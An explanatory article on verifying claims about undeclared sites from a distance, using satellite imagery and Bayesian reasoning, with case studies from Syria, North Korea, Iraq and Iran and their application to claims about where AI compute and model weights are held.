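# Remote verification of undeclared sites and of claims about where AI compute and model weights are held

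## What is being verified, and what can be seen from outside

Remote verification means checking a claim about a site or its contents without entering the site. Arms-control analysts have done this for decades with missile silos, reactors and tunnels, using satellite images and other data collected at a distance. Researchers now propose using the same methods on the data centres where companies build artificial intelligence. A government might say that a tunnel stores equipment, and an AI company might say that it keeps a model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) only in certain buildings. Both claims are about the interior of a site that outsiders can locate but can't see into.

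Anyone who doubts such a claim has four things to find out:

- **Existence.** Is there a site at this spot?
- **Purpose.** What did the owner build it for?
- **Contents.** What does it hold now?
- **Completeness.** Does the owner have anything like it elsewhere?

Evidence about one of these may not help with the next. A photograph of the tunnel mouth shows that the tunnel exists, and the roads, power lines and doors around it give some evidence of its purpose. The photograph doesn't establish what is inside, because a lorry may have emptied the tunnel the night before. It also doesn't show whether there is another tunnel two valleys away. The company's claim is the harder of the two to verify because it includes the word "only". To confirm it, a checker would have to find the file in the named buildings and also establish that no other building anywhere has a copy.

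### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors describe this difference as one between correctness and completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material that states declare under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated form and amount, and complete if the state has left nothing off the list. For about twenty years the agency's inspectors concentrated on correctness at declared facilities and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere. In 1991 they uncovered a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, whose declared sites were already under inspection. The agency's governing board has since held that inspectors have the right and the duty to verify completeness. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information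 and access to more places.

Completeness remains harder to show, even with that access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the states with a comprehensive inspection agreement also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. This does not imply that the 61 were hiding anything, but it shows how long the work takes even when inspectors can enter sites. According to an IAEA article, the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates to a high degree, and a remote checker may have no co-operation at all.

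Ruling out undeclared sites is difficult partly because there is no finite list to check, whereas a checker can work through a declaration line by line. One undeclared site refutes the claim that nothing else exists, while a search that finds nothing supports it only to the extent that the search would have found a site if one existed. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev stated the standard when writing about a 1972 missile treaty: "Compliance is verified when one can reliably detect noncompliance."

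Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a state has an undeclared site. If a search that would find such a site half the time turns up nothing, the chance drops to one in nine. If the search would find it nine times in ten, the chance drops to one in 41. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which analysts seldom know for hidden sites because the ones they miss are never recorded.

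### What the sensors resolve

Most satellite pictures are optical, meaning that the sensor records reflected sunlight. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows two AI data centres, one under construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in Memphis, Tennessee. For October 2024 it uses a free picture of Ajman from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10 m pixels. The picture shows the outline of the plot and a dark line within it. A sharper picture from a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

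The parts of a finished data centre are visible in satellite images with a resolution of about 50 cm, except for the smallest, the fans on air-cooled chillers, which are visible only at resolutions finer than 30 cm. Satellites with a resolution near 30 cm are becoming more common. According to Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026), the Californian imagery company's new factory will be able to make up to 60 satellites of the 30 cm class a year.

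Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work at night. The British company SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, took thermal pictures at up to 3.5 m resolution between June and December 2023, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. Its successor, HotSat-2, was launched on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) dates the start of sales to 29 June. Heat can reveal activity, which optical pictures seldom do once construction is finished. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes imaging a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. This example may not carry over to data centres, because sellers pick their best examples and a refinery is very hot. The roofs, chillers and substations of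 data centres would probably show up at 3.5 m, but the Federation of American Scientists' report did not test this and lists thermal study of data centres as future work.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build images from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal for nuclear arms control by satellite, says that radar and optical sensors together can count missile silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. It calls large-scale silo construction "nearly impossible to conceal".

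The table shows how many pixels of each of these sizes would cover a site of 100,000 square metres, the footprint the developer announced for Ajman. Each count is the site's area divided by the area of one pixel.

| Pixel width | Example | Pixels on the site | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, optical, free | 1,000 | Cleared ground, the outline of a plot |
| 3.5 m | HotSat-2, thermal | about 8,200 | Which buildings or units are warm |
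| 50 cm | Commercial optical | 400,000 | Main halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm | Planet's new class, optical | about 1.1 million | The same parts more clearly; small chiller fans at the very limit |

Clouds and smoke block optical sensors, and thick cloud blocks thermal ones too. A roof blocks both, and radar as well, so a thermal picture shows only how warm the roof is and a radar picture shows only its shape. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking computing power, since it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that optical imagery cannot show chips, but defends its value for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity. It also notes that pictures taken before the roof went on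 can show the foundations, and perhaps how many rows of equipment the hall will take.

The other limit is how often pictures are available. The Federation's account of Ajman relies on eight pictures taken over eighteen months, with a gap of 138 days between November 2024 and April 2025. Satellites pass far more often than that, but free archives keep pictures from only some passes, and a recent high-resolution picture costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A half-built hall would still be visible after a 138-day gap, but a truckload of chips could have arrived and left many times during it.

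### National technical means and the view open to outsiders

Governments had this view first, through their own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection, which diplomats call national technical means. The phrase entered treaty law in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). In Article XII, each side agreed to verify compliance by its own technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same commitments. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the anti-missile treaty with setting the precedent of two rivals openly accepting that each would watch the other from space and agreeing not to interfere.

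The ban on concealment did not oblige either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof. Any AI agreement that used the same wording would have the same gap, because putting chips under a roof is ordinary construction practice.

Later treaties added inspectors on the ground. The last of these, the 2010 New START treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no negotiations on a replacement under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Its promise of non-interference expired too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if someone now blinds or jams an early-warning satellite, intelligence analysts could interpret this as the start of an attack.

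The *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposal would restore the promise and add co-operative displays, in which a state opens its silo doors, or uncovers the warhead section of a missile, as a satellite passes overhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the watching side could count the objects on top of the missile and so work out the maximum number of warheads it carries, but even with the owner's co-operation it could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy.

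The term has broadened in the AI literature. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply it to anything a state can do without the suspected state's permission, including remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. They add that START-style promises on non-interference and data exchange would make remote sensing of data centres more effective.

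Commercial satellites now let people outside government see some of the same things. Planet Labs alone operates more than 200. The IAEA routinely uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues also cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial images to find new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

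Companies and governments can restrict outsiders' access to satellite imagery, as they did during the war with Iran in 2026. In March, Planet and its competitor Vantor restricted pictures of the Middle East. Both companies told reporters that the decision was their own, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, at the US government's request, Planet began to withhold pictures of Iran and the wider conflict region indefinitely. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Space.com, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that this appeared to be the first restriction over so large an area. The title of SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) indicates that Planet resumed supply in July. But in November the New York Times reported restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon that affected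 the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Washington's reason was that Iran could use the pictures to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), published at the end of that month.

European satellites still provide coarser images for free. With those alone, an analyst can often tell that something on the ground has changed but can't identify what it is.

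### Clusters, H100-equivalents and weights

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). A training cluster is a large group of these chips, networked to work together on one model. Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, has room for 200,000 GPUs, and the Federation of American Scientists ranks it among the largest training clusters in operation.

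Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia, when it works with 8-bit numbers. A thousand chips that each run at twice that rate count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. Totals at different precisions are not comparable, because the same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. Two data halls with identical roofs can differ severalfold in H100-equivalents, depending on which chips they contain.

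Training produces a file of model weights that fits on ordinary storage drives. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. When a state moves enriched uranium out of a tunnel, the uranium is no longer there, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place and produces a copy that works just as well.

### Who wants the checks

Local communities need the least information, and images taken from outside serve them best. Residents near Colossus wanted to know whether the site had more gas turbines than its permits allowed, which such images can show because turbines stand in the open. Investors and rival developers mostly want to know whether a builder is keeping to its announced schedule. The research firm SemiAnalysis already sells companies this kind of information, in a data-centre model that draws partly on satellite imagery.

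Export-control officials have a harder problem, because they need to know what is inside a building. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. A picture of the building that the buyer named cannot show whether such chips are there.

The parties to an AI agreement would need the most from verification. No treaty limits data centres or training today, but Wasil and colleagues expect that one could forbid data centres above a set size and training runs above a set amount of computation. Detecting an oversized data centre means checking that the list of declared sites is complete, since a cheating state would be unlikely to declare it. A forbidden training run could take place inside a known data centre with no change to the building. Detection would also need to come early, before the cheating state has gained a meaningful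 lead.

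## Inferring what a building is for from its structure

A roof hides the equipment in a building, but the equipment usually needs things outside the building, such as power lines, cooling water, vents or a place for lorries to unload. Structure-based inference means judging a building's purpose from these features, along with its layout and construction history. A feature is useful if it is a signature, meaning that it is more common at one kind of facility than at others. A guarded fence does little to distinguish a weapons plant from a barracks or a mint, because all three have one.

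### How the analyst proceeds

An analyst begins with a reference set, which is a collection of pictures of facilities whose purpose is known, and notes what the facilities have in common. The Federation of American Scientists drew its list of data-centre features mainly from American sites run by leading AI developers, with some additions from abroad. It calls the patterns "guidelines rather than strict rules". In hot countries, for instance, the substation may be inside a building, so an analyst who had studied only American sites could conclude that a site in the Gulf had no substation. Reference sets for secret facilities are less representative, because they include only the facilities that somebody found.

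Analysts next need to work out which features the process requires, because a list made from pictures will also include features that are only customary. Many data halls have pale roofs, which reflect sunlight, but an owner who wanted to disguise one could cheaply paint the roof brown. The owner would still need some way to remove the heat. Required features are therefore better signatures when an owner has something to hide, although other industries may need the same features.

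The analyst can then use archived pictures to date each stage of construction. Pictures taken before the roof was finished may show pits or unusually thick walls, and later ones show when the owner connected power and water. Long gaps between pictures, like the one at Ajman, limit how firmly the analyst can link the building to other events, such as a purchase of equipment abroad.

After working out the sequence, the analyst lists the other things the building could be and considers how each would look from above. A data hall and a warehouse both have large footprints and flat roofs, so neither feature distinguishes them. According to the Federation, if only trucks and loading areas are visible around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. The list should also include the owner's explanation, which often implies something the analyst can check, such as where a pipe should lead.

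The analyst also needs evidence that could not be wrong for the same reason as the satellite images. A false wall that misleads the analyst in one image will also do so in another, even a sharper one. But it does not affect a soil sample, an invoice for graphite or a photograph taken inside the building, although each of these can mislead for other reasons.

### What a match is worth

It is easy to overrate a match between a building and a reference set. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of one in five is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

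odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the building is the kind sought, divided by the probability of the same observation if the building is something else. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the building is the kind sought.

Suppose an analyst is searching a region for one kind of plant, and 1 in 1,000 of the candidate buildings is such a plant. One arrangement of cooling equipment appears at 95% of these plants and at 1% of the other buildings, so its likelihood ratio is 95. If a building has this arrangement, the odds that it is such a plant rise from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%.

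In a hypothetical set of 100,000 candidate buildings, 100 are plants, and 95 of those plants show the signature. Of the other 99,900 buildings, 999 also show it. An analyst who flagged every match would flag 1,094 buildings and be right about 95 of them, or roughly 9%. The signature is a great help in deciding where to look next, because it cuts the list to about a hundredth of its former length, but a match is a poor basis for an accusation.

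In this example, the 1% of other buildings that show the signature matters more than the 95% of plants that do. If only 75% of plants showed it, the chance that a match is right would fall from 9% to 7%. If 2% of other buildings showed it, that chance would roughly halve. A reference set of known plants can only be used to estimate the share of plants with the signature. To estimate the share of other buildings with it, the analyst has to examine ordinary buildings, and needs many hundreds of them to tell 1% from 2%.

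The starting odds depend on how the analyst found the building. If an informant had named it, and the analyst gave the tip a one-in-five chance of being right, the odds before the match would be 1 to 4. The same signature would then raise them to 95 to 4, a probability of 96%. Two analysts can therefore reasonably disagree about the same picture if one found the building in a search and the other had a tip.

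A second signature can help as much as the first if the two are independent, meaning that plants with the first signature are no likelier than other plants to have the second, and the same is true among the buildings that aren't plants. If the second signature has the same rates as the first, the odds rise by another factor of 95, to 9,025 to 999, and the probability rises from 9% to 90%.

Real signatures are seldom independent. A building that draws a lot of electricity needs a large substation to supply it and a lot of cooling to remove the heat it produces. A foundry that has one of these will probably have the other, so an analyst who has seen the substation learns little from the cooling plant. The table shows this effect by varying how many of the look-alikes, the ordinary buildings that matched on the first signature, also have the second. In every row, 95% of the plants with the first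 signature also have the second.

| Look-alikes that also have the second signature | Likelihood ratio of the second signature | Chance that a double match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 95 | 90% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 95% | 1 | 9% |

The absence of a signature is also evidence. In the example, 5% of plants and 99% of other buildings lack the cooling arrangement, so its absence divides the odds that a building is a plant by about 20. But the 5% comes from plants whose owners were not hiding anything. If an owner knows what analysts look for and hides it, the absence is much weaker evidence.

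### Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour (also known as Al Kibar) in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had removed much of the equipment and buried the rest of the wreckage. It maintained that the building had been a missile-related military installation. By June 2008 the IAEA had received information that the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and inspectors visited the site once that month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes their work and covers nearly every step of the procedure.

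The main reference facility was the reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea, which produces 25 megawatts of heat, uses graphite to slow neutrons, and is cooled by gas. The agency measured the Syrian building in commercial satellite pictures from 2001 to 2007 and found its dimensions comparable to those of the Yongbyon reactor, after allowing for the large part below ground. On its own this is weak evidence, because many buildings are about that size. The agency also acknowledged that known reactors of this type vary in layout. Some are partly underground, for example, and some have no cooling towers. A match is weaker evidence when the reference facilities vary more, because more buildings can match them.

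Syria had apparently also changed the building's outline. A photograph from one of the agency's member states supported the allegation that Syria had added sections of wall and roof to hide the building's configuration.

The most informative satellite pictures date from just after the bombing, when the interior was exposed. Two governments supplied images in which the agency identified:

- a large central hall;
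- a cylindrical radiation shield;
- a containment structure;
- shielding for heat exchangers;
- a pond for spent fuel.

A reactor of this type would need all of these. The agency also obtained its own radar image, which was consistent with the others as far as its resolution allowed. This gave the agency some protection against doctored pictures.

The water supply was the best test of Syria's explanation. A reactor that produces 25 megawatts of heat needs about 0.6 cubic metres of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C passing through. Syria said that the site's pumps supplied a civilian water-treatment works about 5 km to the east. The agency found that the pumps were not connected to the works before the bombing. Pipes could carry river water from the pumps to the building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river downstream of the pump house. A missile building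 would not need pipes of that capacity. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment works. An analyst who had only pictures taken after this change would have found Syria's account plausible.

Some of the agency's other points are weaker. It noted that the site suited a reactor because it had stable ground, few residents and a river nearby, but long stretches of a desert river valley would fit the same description. Syria had argued that the area lacked enough electricity for a reactor. In response, the agency cited buried high-voltage equipment and pumps that were running when the inspectors came, but it concluded only that the supply was "possibly sufficient".

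Ground photographs added detail that pictures from above could not. When the allegations became public, one member state released photographs of a reactor vessel, which it said was at the site. The agency found them "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the size of the containment structure. From the photographs and its other information, the agency estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and 79 access ports. Viewers of such photographs have to trust the supplier about where they were taken. The rough agreement in size between the vessel and the wreckage makes misattribution less likely but does not rule it out.

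The samples that inspectors took in June 2008 contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely because of their shape and distribution. The samples also contained graphite, in grains too small for a purity test, and types of stainless steel that are suitable for reactors but also have other uses. Purchase records were also inconclusive evidence of a reactor. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves concrete as a radiation shield. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, the commission asked for deliveries to stop.

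The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. It could not assess three other locations allegedly connected with the site.

Confirmation came fifteen years later, after the fall of President Assad. Syria's new government had given inspectors unrestricted access, and samples taken in 2024 at one of the three other locations had contained processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). In August 2026 inspectors examined cooling infrastructure at Dair Alzour that had since been uncovered and found it consistent with a reactor, according to Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. At another site, they verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal hidden behind walls that they had to tear down. About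 55 tonnes of it was in the form of fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The IAEA's board then voted unanimously to end the investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear*.

The inference from structure was therefore right, but it relied on a bomb to open the roof and a visit to collect the samples. From the outline and the pumps alone, the agency would have struggled to justify "very likely". It learned of the fuel store from a letter the Syrian government sent in July 2026.

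### Kangson

Enrichment plants are harder to identify than reactors. They contain centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the proportion of the uranium isotope used in reactor fuel and bombs. A centrifuge hall needs power, cooling and floor space, as many factories do, and has no reactor core to shield or cool.

Kangson, near Pyongyang, became publicly known in 2018, when the journalist Ankit Panda and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California identified it as a secret enrichment plant. They combined satellite pictures of a large hall in a walled compound with information from US government sources. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, disagreed in 2020. He argued that the site lacked features he would expect at a plant that handled uranium, and that it more probably made parts for centrifuges. His alternative is difficult to rule out from satellite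 pictures, because a secret parts factory would also be a large hall behind a wall, and the same organisation might well have built it. The size of the hall and the security around it would then be about equally likely under either explanation, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Photographs published in September 2024 strengthened the case that Kangson is an enrichment site. North Korean state media showed centrifuges at an unnamed plant, and the IAEA judged the pictures consistent with the structure of Kangson's main building and its new annex.

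A second building, at Yongbyon, was a fairer test of the method because the IAEA gave its judgment before any pictures of the interior appeared. Bénin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* gives the agency's timeline for its construction. Work started in December 2024 and the outer shell was complete by May 2025. Between June and October the North Koreans connected the building to the power supply and added backup generators and six cooling units.

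In August 2025 the agency judged that the building resembled the plant at Kangson, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. Its head, Rafael Grossi, drew the same comparison in spring 2026. He also said the building was similar to Yongbyon's existing enrichment halls, as BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports.

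The comparison with Kangson was only as reliable as the identification of Kangson itself. If Heinonen was right, a building that resembled Kangson might be another parts factory. The generators and cooling units outside were not distinctive either, because both also appear on the Federation of American Scientists' list of data-centre features. Enrichment was the likelier explanation largely because the building stood inside a nuclear weapons complex.

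On 3 June 2026 a North Korean state newspaper published a photograph of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a new plant, but did not give its location (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). The IAEA compared photographs of the visit with satellite images of the new Yongbyon building under construction and concluded that they showed the same place. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* adds that the building could hold up to 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges).

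The judgement of August 2025 had therefore held up. That result also lends some support to the identification of Kangson, since a building that resembled it turned out to contain centrifuges. However, the photographs come from a government that wants its rivals to believe in its nuclear strength. According to Bénin Web TV, the agency could not determine how many of the cascades were complete or how much they were used.

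The IAEA now describes Kangson as an enrichment site without its earlier reservations. On 28 August 2026 it reported finding indications that enrichment had begun in January in the annex, which North Korea built in 2024. In September Grossi referred to "the ongoing operation of enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon". No inspector has been in the country since 2009, so the agency has been unable to check any of this by sampling, as it did in Syria.

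### Iraq's tanker trucks

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies said with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons, and added that it had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it less than a year old. Until then they had estimated 10 to 100 tonnes and had seen no return to large-scale production. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found no credible sign of production after 1991 and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock that year.

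The US president asked a panel, the WMD Commission, to explain how the intelligence agencies had gone so wrong. It reported in 2005 that the judgement that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons had rested mainly on satellite pictures, which from March 2002 showed trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs they associated with chemical munitions, including unusual security and, in at least one place, freshly levelled topsoil. The most important sign was "Samarra-type" trucks, distinctive tankers that had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War.

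This history suggested that a chemical shipment would probably involve one of these tankers, but it did not show how often the tankers visited depots that held no chemical weapons. The commission pointed out that they might have been there to supply water or put out fires. Suppose a tanker was present at 90% of chemical shipments and 60% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a sighting would raise a 20% probability of a chemical shipment to only 27%. The tankers were easier to explain innocently than the return pipe that the agency could point to at Dair Alzour, which would have served no purpose in a missile building.

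The analysts went on to build further conclusions on the tankers. As the WMD Commission reconstructed it, the reasoning ran as follows:

1. Samarra-type trucks are at suspect sites.
2. Their presence indicates chemical-weapons activity.
3. The number of shipments shows that Iraq has already distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done so, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

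The first statement is an observation and the other three are inferences. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the last would have only a 51% chance. The commission criticised the agencies for basing one assessment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty in each, which made the final judgement appear far more certain than it was.

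The analysts also misread the apparent increase in activity. In 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons programmes, and in March 2002 it expanded coverage of suspect sites. The analysts began to see more truck movements that month. Many did not know that the coverage had changed and attributed the increase to Iraqi activity.

Photographing a site more often can make activity there seem to increase when it hasn't. If a tanker is at a depot one day in ten, an analyst who receives four pictures a month will see it about once every ten weeks. With twenty pictures a month, the analyst will see it about twice a month. The sensible measure is the share of pictures that contain a tanker, but this works only for sites with a record from before the number of pictures increased. The Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the sites that mattered most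 to the analysts' case, had no such record because satellites had not regularly photographed it before March 2002.

After the war, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery re-examined Al Musayyib using the results of ground inspections and interviews with former commanders. It concluded that the activity there was conventional maintenance and logistics. The levelled soil could have been routine work. One Iraqi source said the supposed special security was connected with miscellaneous jobs at the depot.

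Other kinds of evidence might have exposed the mistake earlier, but the agencies had little. They rated none of their informants' reports on chemical production as highly reliable and only six as moderately reliable. One report said that a castor-oil factory could be used to make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, and decided that the factory could make both.

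Much of the remaining confidence came from a separate belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. That belief relied overwhelmingly on a single Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, whom US intelligence had not been able to question directly. An analyst who counted the biological case as separate support for the chemical one was in effect relying on Curveball's account as well as the pictures of the trucks.

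The commission considered it reasonable for the analysts to believe that Iraq could still make chemical weapons, since the country had possessed a large chemical arsenal before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors afterwards. The analysts' error was to conclude from this that Iraq had restarted production.

Analysts made a related mistake about the mobile laboratories. When satellite images showed no laboratory at a place an informant had named, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it. The commission found no indication that they had considered whether the laboratories existed. Even a weak search that found nothing should have slightly lowered their confidence that the laboratories were real.

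## Hardened and underground sites

Owners harden a facility to survive attack, usually by burying it under rock, soil or reinforced concrete. Burial also removes much of the evidence that analysts used at Dair Alzour. Analysts cannot measure the outline of a hall dug into a mountain or see into it from above during construction, so they have to rely on the few places where it connects with the surface.

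### What burial leaves visible

A working hall needs entrances, air, electricity and deliveries, and the builders have to put the excavated rock somewhere.

| Visible feature | What an analyst can learn from it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel entrance | The largest vehicle or machine that fits | Whether two entrances lead to the same halls |
| Heap of excavated rock | Roughly how much the builders dug out, and when | How they divided up the space |
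| Ventilation shaft | That people or machines will work inside | What work they will do |
| Power line | That the site draws electricity from outside | How much more comes from generators inside |
| Road | When traffic is heavy | What the lorries carry |
| Fence or wall | That the owner wants to keep people out | Whether there is anything inside yet |
| Reinforced or filled entrance | That the owner fears an attack | Whether the tunnel is in use |

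Several of these features are visible at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that Iran is building beside its Natanz enrichment plant. Its entrances are about 6 m wide and 8 m tall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023). They are large enough for lorries, as most uses of a tunnel require. In 2024 analysts saw a probable ventilation shaft under construction near the eastern entrances. A power line runs to it above ground and then goes underground, according to an explainer carried with Iran International's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for first time* (2026).

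Shafts are also a weakness in wartime. Iran International notes that attackers aimed bombs directly at the shafts of two other Iranian tunnel sites, Fordow and Shahid Boroujerdi, whose plans had become public. Owners therefore have a military reason to disguise shafts even if they have nothing to hide from inspectors, so a site may have shafts that an analyst doesn't see.

A filled entrance is easier to interpret. Earth pushed into a tunnel mouth slows the owner as well as a raiding party, so the owner probably does not expect to drive through that entrance much in the near future.

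### Estimating depth

An analyst estimates depth with a terrain model, a digital map of ground height. The analyst subtracts the height of the tunnel entrance from the height of the ground above the halls' probable location. If the tunnel runs level, the difference is the thickness of the rock above its floor.

According to Noon Post, the western entrances at Pickaxe Mountain are about 1,512 m above sea level, the eastern ones about 1,445 m, and the ridge about 1,590 m. Under the ridge, a level tunnel from the west would have 78 m of rock above it, and one from the east would have 145 m.

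These numbers depend on the point on the surface from which the analyst measures and on the assumption that the tunnels are level. Measuring from the 1,608 m summit instead of the ridge raises the western figure from 78 m to 96 m. A tunnel that descends 1 m for every 50 m of its length is 10 m deeper after half a kilometre. The two pairs of entrances at Pickaxe Mountain differ in height by 67 m, so some tunnels must slope unless the complex has more than one level or there are two complexes.

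Published depth estimates vary accordingly. The James Martin Center in California estimated 80 to 100 m in 2023. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that has followed the site since construction began, estimates at least 100 m. Its analysts Albright, Burkhard and Hannah had already judged in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (January 2022) that the halls would be deeper than those at Fordow. The main enrichment halls at Natanz are only 8 m below ground. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also a Washington think tank, cautioned in September 2026 that satellite images could not reliably establish the depth or the internal design.

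The difference between 80 m and 145 m of granite could matter a great deal to someone planning an air strike, but it helps little in working out what the halls are for, since any owner who fears bombs will dig as deep as it can afford to.

### Estimating volume from excavated rock

Broken rock takes up more room than it did in the mountain, because gaps open up between the pieces. The ratio between the two volumes is the swelling factor, so:

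volume of the cavity = volume of loose rock ÷ swelling factor

An analyst can measure the volume of a heap by subtracting a terrain model made before the digging from one made afterwards. If the heaps outside a tunnel contain 300,000 cubic metres of loose rock and the swelling factor is 1.5, the builders have dug out about 200,000 cubic metres.

The factor is an estimate, since it depends on the type of rock and how tightly it has settled. With a factor of 1.3, the same heaps would imply a cavity of 231,000 cubic metres, and with 1.7, one of 176,000. The heap volume would also be wrong by a tenth if the heaps average 10 m high and the terrain model is off by 1 m in height.

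A heap may also contain rock from outside the cavity, such as rock cut from the hillside to make a road, and some of the rock from the cavity may have been moved or reused elsewhere. In 2025 analysts noticed that a heap near the eastern entrances of Pickaxe Mountain had changed shape, and they thought Iran had probably used some of the rock to cover an extension to one of the tunnels.

Even an exact volume wouldn't establish the site's layout or contents. A cavity of 200,000 cubic metres could be 4.2 km of tunnel as wide and tall as the Pickaxe Mountain entrances, or halls 10 m high with 20,000 square metres of floor. It could hold centrifuges, missiles or grain. The calculation is more useful for ruling out a very large hall, which couldn't have produced only a small heap of excavated rock unless the builders removed the rest.

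Changes in a heap of excavated rock can be more informative than its size. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Imagery Update*, compared images of Pickaxe Mountain from May and October 2022 and found that one western heap had grown considerably. Iran had just dug a new entrance nearby, which could have supplied the rock, but the extent and colour of the fresh material suggested to them that the builders were also tunnelling deeper into the mountain.

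### Why a small centrifuge plant is hard to identify

Uranium enrichment plants can be small and use little electricity. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and turning natural uranium into 25 kg of weapons-grade material, about enough for one bomb, takes roughly 5,000 of them. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. A plant that made one bomb's worth a year would therefore use 250,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of 29 kilowatts. Older centrifuges need several times more, but a generator towed behind a lorry could still supply them.

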